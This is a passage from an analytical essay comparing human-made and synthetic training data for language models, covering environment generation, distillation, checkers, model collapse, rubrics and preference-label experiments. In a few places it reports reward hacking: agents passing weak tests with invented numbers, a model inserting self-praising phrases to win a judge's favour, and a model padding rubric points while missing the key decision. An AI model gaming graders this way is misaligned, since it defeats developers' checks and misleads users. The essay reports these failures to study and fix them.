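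The first half of this prediction did fairly well. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put prices between $200 and $2,000. There is also good evidence that training on bad tasks can make a model worse. In one comparison by Pandya and colleagues, training a model on shallow copies of websites lowered its accuracy on real sites from 80% to 75%, while training on deeper copies of the same kinds of site raised it to 85%. Repairing a single environment raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

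The second half held up less well, because automatically generated tasks can also be good ones. Ye and colleagues trained a model on about 8,000 automatically generated tasks without filtering them, and it scored 17.1% on DeepSWE, a test of software repair. Trained instead on a random 3,000 of the tasks that survived cleaning and filtering, it scored 19.1%, and with all 5,545 it scored 21.7%. Models did the cleaning and filtering by looking for leaked solutions, reviewing the graders' decisions, and attempting each task repeatedly so that the researchers could drop those that always or never passed. Erdil and colleagues were right that a lab should spend heavily on each task, but it can spend some of that money on computing instead of specialists.

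### Better environments and the trend

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argued that finally getting good environments would not make a lab leap ahead. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 and would continue to do so, so he didn't expect them to push progress above its existing trend. That trend was always the sum of many advances, each of which felt enormous to the people working on it, and it would have slowed without a steady supply of them.

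One objection is that the labs had barely started on good environments, so the past trend couldn't include their effect. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful. By the same reasoning, the benefit of spending another million dollars on human-made tasks is only the difference between what those tasks add and what the money would have added elsewhere, such as in computing or research.

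He also thought that environments might improve more from labs learning how to make them than from higher spending. If so, environments could explain a good deal of recent progress even if buying more of them explained much less. This was his judgement, without an experiment to separate the effects of knowledge and spending.

### How much of the building models now do

In the same post, Greenblatt wrote that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and guessed that it might take about three more years before they could. A little over a year later, models were doing most of the work of building environments for programming tasks.

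Early pipelines built tasks from existing records of programmers' work. Kourabi and Patel describe one that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, had a model work out how to install each project, and kept the 21,336 tasks whose tests failed before the change and passed after it. Less than 5% of the changes yielded usable tasks, but nobody had to write them. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that produced over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across roughly 120,000 environments, which would be very expensive to build by hand.

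Later systems depend less on such records. Ye and colleagues' agents needed only the source code. They chose a feature, removed it, wrote the prompt, and ran the original code to write the tests. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), agents running Qwen3.8-Max turned software projects into 10,159 environments in which a model must rebuild the whole project from a description. The agents then revised each environment for up to 12 rounds, making the projects larger and their parts more interdependent.

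A smaller model trained on successful attempts from these environments improved from 23.8% to 46.4% on a test of building whole projects. Without the rounds of revision, it reached 41.3%. Part of the gain comes from Qwen3.8-Max, which produced the solutions the smaller model copied and scored 55.9% itself. The environments also contain about two million tests, most of them inherited from the original projects. Programmers wrote those to check their own software, and no AI company paid them. Automatic pipelines therefore replace annotators but still depend on some human work.

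For office work, the evidence is more mixed. Models generated all 1,000 tool-use environments in *Agent World Model* (2026), including the databases and checking code. According to the overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, more than 85% built successfully on the first try, though a program that runs may not simulate a workplace realistically. For Pandya and colleagues' applications, people wrote short descriptions and models turned them into working software. Reinforcement learning in five of these applications raised a model's score on unseen tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%.

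Building Mercor's legal environments still takes a lot of human work. A lawyer describes a real project and outlines its emails and files, models help fill them in, and the lawyer writes questions and a rubric. Foody says that people are needed most for the questions and rubrics. He argues that a lab trying to improve Anthropic's Fable can't rely on Fable to list the criteria for its own mistakes, because it might get half of the criteria wrong. Kourabi and Patel, who don't sell rubrics, also reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most of them. Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, roughly the hours of 5,000 full-time workers.

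He allows exceptions for some programming tasks, for computer security (where one agent can attack and another defend), and for training a weaker model on a stronger model's tasks. Some office work should also be an exception. When Pandya and colleagues' system writes a question about a bank balance, it gets the answer by querying the database, so the model that writes the question doesn't have to be better at banking than the model that answers it. Foody's argument is much stronger for a lawyer's memo, which has no such record to check it against.

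## How synthetic data is made, and where it fails

A model that trains on everything it writes learns nothing new, because the text only reflects what it could already produce. Synthetic data becomes useful when something besides that model contributes to it, such as a person's example, a stronger model, a code interpreter or a check that rejects bad output. Identifying these contributions also shows how much the data still depends on human work.

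### Prompts, answers and rewritten text

One simple method starts with seeds, which are example prompts that people wrote. A program gives a model a few seeds, prompts it for more of the same kind, removes near-copies, and then repeats the process. The seeds show which kinds of request matter, and the model adds variations based on its training.

Using more computation at this stage can produce better prompts. *Autodata* (2026) compared two sets of 2,800 legal prompts, made from the same documents with the same generating model. An agent produced one set by working in a loop, while each prompt in the other set was written in a single pass. A small model scored 0.441 on a legal test after reinforcement learning on the agent's prompts, compared with 0.377 after training on the single-pass prompts. A model about a hundred times larger scored 0.404 without the extra training.

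The prompts then need answers, which usually come from a stronger model. A program collects the stronger model's replies, filters them, and fine-tunes the weaker model on them with the same loss that developers use for annotators' answers. This is called distillation, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. It can give the student knowledge it lacked, but only knowledge that already existed in the teacher. For example, SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes making new pre-training data with the company's own models and stronger open ones.

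Distillation makes human work harder to count. If the teacher model's developer paid thousands of experts to annotate data, the student model gets some of the benefit, but its developer pays only to run the teacher. A company can therefore train on purely synthetic data and still depend on annotators whom another company paid.

For pre-training and mid-training, developers also have models rewrite existing text. Reflection, an American AI company, describes several methods in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its system turns derivations from research papers into problems by supplying the necessary context and withholding the result. It also rewrites questions from online forums and has a model answer them without seeing the forum's accepted answer. Other models then score the new answers, and the system keeps correct ones even if their reasoning differs from that of the accepted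 answer.

In these cases the new information comes from a scientist or a forum user whom no AI company paid. The rewriting model fills in steps that the original skipped, which makes the text better for teaching but can introduce mistakes. Reflection therefore checks the results against source answers, by calculation or by running code where it can.

Rewriting can produce very large amounts of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens to pre-train its open models. Four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens each. The team still chose a mixture with a lot of web text, because that mixture had the best predicted scores at full scale.

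### Keeping the attempts that pass

A developer can also have a model attempt each problem many times, keep the attempts that a checker accepts, and fine-tune on those. The new information comes from the checker's verdicts, so the checker's mistakes end up in the data.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and gets 25% of them right. That gives 4,000 correct attempts and 12,000 wrong ones. If the checker accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones, the developer keeps 4,240 solutions, of which 240, or 5.7%, are wrong. A false-pass rate of 2% is realistic for a good checker. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compared its checker with human reviewers on 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs, and the checker rejected two of the valid outputs and accepted two of the invalid ones.

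The share of wrong solutions can be much higher than 5.7% if some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the model always solves 250 problems and never solves the other 750. The pass rate is still 25%, and the checker still accepts about 240 wrong attempts, but all of them are now on the 750 hard problems. Each hard problem has a 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%, chance of at least one false pass, so about 207 of them enter the dataset with only wrong solutions. If the developer keeps one solution per problem to stop easy problems from dominating, the dataset has 250 correct solutions and 207 wrong ones. That makes 45% of the solutions wrong, all on the problems where the model most needs help.

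Requiring at least two accepted attempts per problem would reduce the 207 to about 30, but it would also discard problems that the model solved correctly only once. The requirement works only if the checker's mistakes are random, because a test with a loophole will accept the same wrong answer every time.

Before the model attempts any questions, Reflection removes yes-or-no questions and those with very common answers, such as 0, 1 or π, because a model can learn to guess these instead of working them out. It also removes questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, since this often means the answer key is wrong.

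Checkers can also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a public set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Dropping the tasks that a model always or never passes doesn't solve this. A test that rejects some correct fixes and accepts others produces a pass rate in the middle range, which makes the task look ideal for training. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the originals. Filtering by pass rate brought no such gain.

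### Self-play

In self-play, the model writes both the problems and the solutions, so the data is curated by whatever decides which attempts count. Li and colleagues call this the anchor. STaR keeps a line of reasoning if it ends in an answer already known to be right. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter, which shows what a piece of code does regardless of what the model predicted. TTRL has no outside source and treats the most common answer among many attempts as correct.

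The anchor limits what a model can learn. If a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of its attempts, the majority vote will usually be right, and training on it will raise that rate. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training makes the mistake more frequent. Li and colleagues note that the accuracy of such labels can fall as the generated problems get harder, so a majority vote is least reliable on the harder problems, where the model has the most to learn.

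A code interpreter doesn't have this weakness, and it takes no annotator time because programmers had already built it for other purposes. But it can only check work that can be run as code.

### Preference labels from a model

A model can also replace human annotators in comparing answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, such as that answers should be truthful and should not encourage violence. A model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and the revised answers become fine-tuning data. A model then picks the better answer from each of many pairs, relying on some of the principles and on what it has already learned in training about good answers. Those choices train the reward model.

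Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased, and model labels as consistent but biased. This difference matters more as a dataset grows, because random mistakes mostly cancel out. If a judging model rates its own style higher, as several studies have found, the same bias affects every comparison, and collecting more comparisons won't remove it.

Model labels are far cheaper than human ones, so developers can use people only for the labels that matter most. Lambert cites work in which people judged the difficult comparisons and a model judged the rest, which seemed to work better than having the model judge them all. He doesn't think AI feedback will ever fully replace human data.

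### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, but when the student is used, it has to continue its own text. One badly chosen word can lead it into a passage unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer while the teacher scores every token. Training minimises

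$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y is the student's answer, and s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written before token t. The student's probabilities for the next token are π_θ, and the teacher's are π_T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. In words, the formula says: at every point in the student's own answers, bring its expectations about the next token closer to the teacher's.

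Suppose the next word in a maths solution could be "add" or "multiply". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. Developers often score only the word the student wrote, using log π_T − log π_θ. "Add" would score −0.98 and become less likely, while "multiply" would score +1.25 and become more likely.

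The measure is called a "reverse" divergence because it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The penalty is therefore largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely, and very small when the student leaves out one of several good alternatives. The teacher scores every token, whereas a test suite gives one score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. But the two models usually need to divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of teacher.

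DeepSeek uses this method to combine skills. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained one model with the experts as its teachers. The experts had learned from examples and reward models, so the new information entered during their training.

The teacher can also be the same model with extra help. Lambert describes how the maker of the coding tool Cursor had a judge model check its coding model's attempts against a list of common bugs. When the judge found a bug, it inserted a hint. The company then trained the model to behave more as it did with the hint, even when the hint was absent. All the new information comes from the hint, and so from whoever drew up the list of bugs.

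### Model collapse

A model repeatedly trained on its own output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Rare facts and styles disappear, and small mistakes grow from one generation of the model to the next. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known account in *Nature* in 2024.

Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about the disease, and neither can later models if each trains only on the previous one's output. Common facts and common mistakes are very unlikely to disappear this way.

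Keeping the original texts in the training mixture prevents this loss, because every generation then trains on at least one mention of the disease. Using several teacher models also helps, since they are unlikely to have lost the same information. Filters can remove mistakes but can't restore missing information, and a filter that favours one style may narrow the data further. Lambert writes that collapse mostly affects models trained on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and that these precautions largely avoid it.

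Model developers in 2026 take similar precautions. In the main part of Beam's mid-training, 10% of the mixture was high-quality data kept from pre-training. Reflection also gave different jobs to many open models so that no single model's quirks would dominate, and deliberately varied the tone and level of detail of its synthetic tasks. *K2-Horizon* combined its synthetic text with a lot of web text. These projects show that developers can train capable models on trillions of synthetic tokens, but not which precaution helped most, since nobody trained the same large model without them.

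Synthetic data may still narrow in subtler ways. Li and colleagues warn that each generation may pass on the teacher's style or the filter's biases to the next, so a dataset can grow while its contents become less varied.

Collapse is a good reason to keep text that people wrote, but it isn't much of a reason to pay for more annotation, because most of that text is already on the web. It therefore only partly supports the claim, sometimes made, that AI companies will always need human data.

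### How many machine-made tasks are sound

A generated task can go wrong in more ways than a single generated answer. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a model must be able to carry out the task, the task must have a valid solution, and the grader must be reliable.

*GLM-5* describes a typical way to generate command-line tasks. A model brainstorms drafts from a set of real tasks, an agent builds each draft into a working environment with tests, and a second agent improves it using human-written rubrics. More than 90% of the environments built successfully. Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (2026) generates tasks in practice versions of email and other applications. It lets the generating model query the application's database and gives it a few human-written examples. In both systems, people supply a small number of examples or rules, and the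 facts come from running the software.

But a task can build successfully and still be useless. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read the instructions, tests and set-up files in three public collections of command-line tasks. It called a task clean if a capable agent that followed the instructions would pass and the tests actually checked the work.

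| Collection | Clean | Tests too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

A weak test might check only that a file has the right format, so an agent could pass by filling it with invented numbers. The remaining tasks had other faults, such as instructions that contradicted the tests.

GPT-5.4 didn't run any of the tasks, and its verdicts are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing those verdicts. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. The true share of clean tasks in TMax may therefore be well below 35.8%. TerminalTraj also did badly in *Terminal-World* (2026), scoring 1.09 for the match between its tasks and environments, while the best collections scored close to 3. The paper's own collection scored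 highest, which is a reason for some caution.

Removing bad tasks seems to help a great deal. Yao and colleagues dropped the flagged tasks and those that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two attempts, which cut TMax from about 14,400 tasks to about 3,500. They also added a small penalty for agents that repeated themselves. With both changes, the gains from reinforcement learning were on average 106% larger on one test and 30% larger on another. The filtering probably accounts for much of the improvement, but these averages don't separate its effect from that of the penalty.

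Other audits found far more usable tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a model could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in newly generated websites, but three rounds of repair raised this to 90.7%. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that only 8 of 144 sampled tasks were invalid. These audits mainly checked whether the tasks made sense and could be done, which is much easier to achieve than also having tests that nobody can cheat. Few tasks in some public collections are usable, but this isn't true of machine-made tasks in general.

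Carefully curated tests have many defects too. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leading test of command-line work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, but the test's maintainers repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%, for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Because estimates for a single test differ this much, a 64% defect rate for machine-made tasks and a 31% rate for curated ones do not show that people are twice as careful.

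Imperfect tasks can also be useful. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on generated tasks and adapted datasets outperformed a 480-billion-parameter coding model on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### What recent model reports describe

Developers now routinely use synthetic data to build models. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes programming tasks that automated pipelines build from real software projects as a major source of synthetic coding data, and cites the developers of Kimi, GLM-5 and Cursor. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, GLM-5, and models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among the leading models whose developers used newer forms of distillation.

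DeepSeek gives synthetic data the most prominent role. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that the model's post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline. The company built automated systems to generate data and environments, then increased the number of tasks and attempts. This is good evidence that a lab can keep improving its post-training data without having people write each item. It doesn't show how much of the model's improvement came from data, because DeepSeek also changed the model's design and pre-training, and the additional attempts required more computing.

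Reflection's report is especially useful because the company tried open-source, purchased and synthetic tasks in the same project. Reflection began with several million tasks for reinforcement learning and kept nearly one million, removing many that were too easy as well as many that were faulty. The open-source tasks were useful early on but needed heavy filtering. Tasks from data vendors were good and difficult, but expensive. Reflection found that its own synthetic pipelines could produce enough tasks of the quality and difficulty it needed, though it continued to use purchased ones.

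Reflection also paid experts to review the automated quality checks. When they found a check that did not match its purpose, Reflection rewrote it and applied the new version to the whole collection. An hour of this work can affect thousands of tasks, far more than an hour spent writing a single task.

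## Human and synthetic data compared in experiments

A fair comparison of human and synthetic data would train one copy of a model on items made by people and another copy on the same number of items made by a model. It would then evaluate both copies on a test that favours neither kind of data. Few published trials do all of this, and several come from companies that sell human data.

### Written answers

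Natural Instructions, a 2022 collection, contains 61 tasks with human-written instructions and 193,000 examples. A model generated most of another collection, Unnatural Instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on Unnatural Instructions worked about as well as training on carefully curated human data, although the generated examples were somewhat noisy.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) compares human and synthetic data for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned a model on either solutions written and checked by people or solutions written by another model. The model-written solutions worked better, even when their final answers were wrong.

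The researchers think this happens because model-written text is closer to what the trained model would have produced. When they paraphrased the human solutions to sound more like the model, those worked better too. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the exact wording of its examples, so if a mathematician writes "clearly n is even" where the model would spell out three steps, much of the training goes into imitating the shortcut. And a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps.

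Expert answers can also score badly because of how a test is marked. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the experts' answers in HealthBench don't score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics. For example, a doctor might give a worried parent two sentences of good advice, while the rubric lists a dozen things worth mentioning. A model that copied such answers perfectly would still get a poor mark. This may partly explain why the medical model that Gunjal and colleagues fine-tuned on experts' answers did so poorly on HealthBench.

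### Small sets and who wrote them

*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the classic argument for fine-tuning on a small number of good examples. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, and evaluators rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. People wrote the examples, but about three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest, so the result is good evidence for careful selection but not for hiring annotators.

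Later small datasets for reasoning contain even less human writing. LIMO (2025) used about 800 maths problems, with solutions chosen largely from the output of reasoning models. The s1 dataset (2025) has 1,000 questions. According to *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generated the reasoning in the dataset's first version, and DeepSeek-R1 generated it in the second.

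DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was better but much longer, and very small models did poorly when trained on it. Repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way, and one answer contained the word "wait" 577 times.

The small sets show that a developer can sometimes replace a large dataset with a well-chosen one, at least when the model already has the skill, a condition Li and colleagues point out. However, stronger models wrote most or all of the reasoning in LIMO and s1, so the success of these two sets is hardly evidence for the value of human-written reasoning.

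The OpenThoughts project (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices more thoroughly. It built a reasoning set of about a million examples by varying the source of the questions, the filters and the teacher model in separate experiments. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of many. Filtering questions by difficulty, as judged by a model, also helped, but filtering the answers brought no significant gain. Training on answers from QwQ-32B gave better results than training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher on tests.

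Filtering answers didn't help, although removing faulty tasks helped a lot in reinforcement learning. This is probably because a wrong final answer is only a few tokens of the long solution that the student model copies, whereas a faulty grader can reverse the reward for the whole attempt. OpenThoughts compared ways of making synthetic answers, so it doesn't show how answers from paid human writers would have done.

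### Preference labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. The researchers trained reward models on either people's choices or a model's choices, then used those reward models for reinforcement learning. The two kinds of label gave comparable results for summaries, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. AI labels could also improve a model even when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained.

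Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm interested in funding annotation tools, quotes this study but expects human data to remain critical for at least a decade. Its argument is about fields such as law and medicine, where no program can check the work. Lee and colleagues didn't test those fields, and most people can judge a summary without training.

A newer experiment, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), combined human and synthetic labels. It used two public collections of preference pairs, 161,000 from conversations with an assistant and 93,000 from summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o labelled the pairs first. The researchers then trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and used it to find those most likely to be wrong.

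For each pair, the researchers subtracted the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o had rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o had preferred. For example, a difference of 3 fits the pattern the reward model learned from the whole collection, so the method keeps GPT-4o's label. A difference of −3 contradicts the pattern so strongly that the method reverses the label automatically. A difference of −0.2 leaves the label in doubt, so a person labels the pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable GPT-4o labels, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

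The process used human labels for 6% of the conversation pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500). On held-back pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. When the researchers started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on conversations stayed at about 75% without human labels and reached 87.7% with them.

The researchers then relabelled each whole collection with the final reward model and trained a small language model on the result. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model without preference training.

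| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| All human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The targeted mixture did better than all the human labels, but this result overstates what 6% of the labels can do. Xu and colleagues used labels that people had given years earlier, and they had already cleaned them. They had trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the 20–25% that conflicted with its predictions. A company starting without labels couldn't do that. The cleaned labels are also probably easier for another reward model to predict than people's real choices. Xu and colleagues argue that people would make fewer mistakes with fewer pairs to label, which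 is plausible, but they didn't test this.

The top two rows may matter more. Before cleaning, human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points for conversations and 0.2 points for summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, chance can easily move such figures by a point. These small differences agree with Lee and colleagues' results. For conversations, cleaning the human labels brought a larger gain than collecting them instead of using GPT-4o's.

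### Rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared doctors' rubrics with model-written ones by training copies of the same small medical model on about 3,500 prompts. Training with doctors' rubrics gave a score of 34.8% on HealthBench. Rubrics that a model wrote after reading a reference answer gave 35.9%, and rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone gave 32.0%. A judge that marked each answer out of ten, with no rubric, gave 23.9%. Compared with using that judge, the rubrics written from the prompt alone produced about three quarters of the gain that doctors' rubrics did.

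The 1.1-point lead of the best generated rubrics is small enough to be due to chance. Those rubrics also depended on people, because experts had written or approved the reference answers. A model scored 20.4% when trained to copy the experts' answers and 35.9% when trained with rubrics that another model made from them. Even allowing for HealthBench's bias towards training with rubrics, how the lab used the human work seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric.

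Another team at Scale AI got results more favourable to people. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,500 everyday prompts or 1,864 science and maths prompts. They compared human rubrics with rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini, and then tried adding criteria to the human rubrics during training. These are five of their nine measures:

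| Test | Before | Generated rubrics | Human rubrics | Human rubrics plus added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Science and maths prompts, rubric score | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

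Human rubrics did better than generated ones on seven of the nine measures. On the two rubric scores, generated rubrics produced about 60% of the improvement that human ones did, but those scores favour human rubrics because people wrote the test rubrics to the same guidelines as the human training rubrics. On AlpacaEval, a general test in which a judge model compares answers, the human rubrics' lead disappeared after an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers. Human rubrics also had no lead on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test.

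Combining human and synthetic criteria worked better than using either alone. During training, o3-mini compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and added criteria for differences that the human rubric had missed. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to write "The following advice is the most relevant" because the judge wrongly rewards such claims. An annotator writing a rubric months earlier would be unlikely to anticipate this.

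Tkachenko and colleagues tested generated rubrics with newer models. GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for professional, medical and consumer tasks, and a judge used them to rank answers from eight other models. With the best method, these rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with rankings from experts' rubrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Very roughly, the two rankings would agree on which of two answers is better about 65% of the time. Even this method used experts' reasoning for the legal and financial tasks and experts' answers for the medical ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) suggests that the disagreement arises partly because generated rubrics often miss the detailed clinical criteria that people include.

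It is hard to judge whether a correlation of 0.43 is poor, because Tkachenko and colleagues didn't measure how well two experts' rubrics would agree with each other. The InstructGPT annotators, comparing much simpler answers, agreed 73% of the time. Experts' rubrics can also be vague, which is partly why the researchers excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks. They recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Their employer, Handshake AI, has a commercial interest in this advice because it supplies experts to AI labs, but the advice is reasonable on this evidence.

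Training on generated rubrics can make a model's answers much worse, though this may not be because the rubrics were generated rather than written by people. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on generated medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, in which doctors checked whether the answer got the main decision right. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

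The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that the model earned points only by meeting every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss. Adding up separate points was therefore a large part of the problem, because the model could miss the important decision and make up the points with easy advice. Points from human rubrics are usually added up in the same way, but the researchers didn't train a copy of the model on human rubrics for comparison.

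### Tasks

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) comes close to a fair comparison of human and synthetic data for programming. The researchers trained two copies of one model in the same software environments. One copy also got written descriptions of problems and tests for checking the fixes. The other got only the environments and had to create its own problems, solve them and check the solutions. The second copy did better throughout training on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two tests of software repair.

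The first copy had a fixed set of tasks, while the second could keep generating new ones. The second may have done better because its tasks were more varied, rather than individually better, although a lab would also have this advantage in practice. The comparison doesn't cover the expensive environments that Mechanize's founders recommend.

Mercor's best evidence that expert data improves models at office work is a test it published in January 2026. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes how the company Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 874 of Mercor's expert-made tasks in a single pass. The model was then tested on Mercor's own benchmark, APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The benchmark included none of the tasks or simulated workplaces used in training.

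The share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt nearly doubled from 3.8%, or about 18 of 480 tasks, and it tripled in corporate law. The average score, which gives credit for partly successful work, also nearly doubled, from 12.1%. These are large gains from fewer than 1,000 items, but the model still failed more than 90% of the tasks.

The test did not include a copy of GLM 4.6 trained on 874 synthetic tasks, so it shows that training on expert tasks helps, but not that experts had to make them. In Mercor's example, the model has to determine whether a company's payments to shareholders comply with US tax law. Before training, it assumed that the payments matched the shareholders' stakes. Afterwards, it read the tax code, ran calculations and found that one shareholder had been overpaid. A synthetic task with a deliberate error in the accounts might also teach a model to check the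 figures. Knowing which errors would matter to a tax lawyer is harder, and it may well be worth paying an expert for that.

Mercor both sells the training data and wrote the test. Even if the two share no tasks, Mercor's experts may use similar formats and grading criteria in both, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy Mercor's rubrics. A test written by someone else would help rule this out.

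Foody and colleagues conclude that hundreds of examples are enough for real gains, "not tens of thousands", and that more data would probably bring more improvement. The first conclusion doesn't support the idea that labs must keep buying much more data. The second relies on extending a nearly straight line from one pass through 874 tasks, which is a weak basis for predicting the effect of 10,000 more.

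### Lambert's division of labour

Lambert thinks synthetic data are better than human data where models have become more reliable than people, a change he dates to models of GPT-4's class. He still considers people essential at the limits of what models can do, for guiding training, and for providing ground truth, the correct answers or judgements against which developers check everything else.

Some of the experiments fit this well. GPT-4o's labels for summaries were about as useful as people's, and models summarise reliably. The best model-generated medical rubrics needed experts' reference answers as ground truth. Xu and colleagues' method stopped improving without human labels.

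Other results don't fit. In *Shape of Thought*, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human ones. The model's reliability can't explain this. A better explanation is that its writing was more similar to the student model's. Human rubrics also beat generated ones by about as much on everyday prompts (2.2 points) as on science and maths (2.1), whereas Lambert's rule suggests that people should matter more on the harder material. Perhaps people are especially good at knowing what other people want from an ordinary reply. In the self-play experiment, running the code provided the ground truth, so people are needed to provide it only where no program can.

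The claim about the frontier is the hardest to judge. In most of these experiments, the trained model had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and much stronger models wrote the answers, labels or rubrics. This favours synthetic data, because a task at the limit of the trained model's ability may be easy for a stronger one. A leading lab training its best model has no stronger model to copy. But the older trials may also underestimate synthetic data, because they used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far weaker than the models labs can now use to generate data.

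A direct test would be to train one copy of a leading model on 1,000 legal tasks from experts and another on 1,000 generated tasks. Lawyers who had worked on neither set would then grade the outputs without knowing which copy produced them. A leading lab could easily afford this test and may already have run it, but would have little reason to publish the results.

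## What annotators are paid, and what their work costs against automated generation

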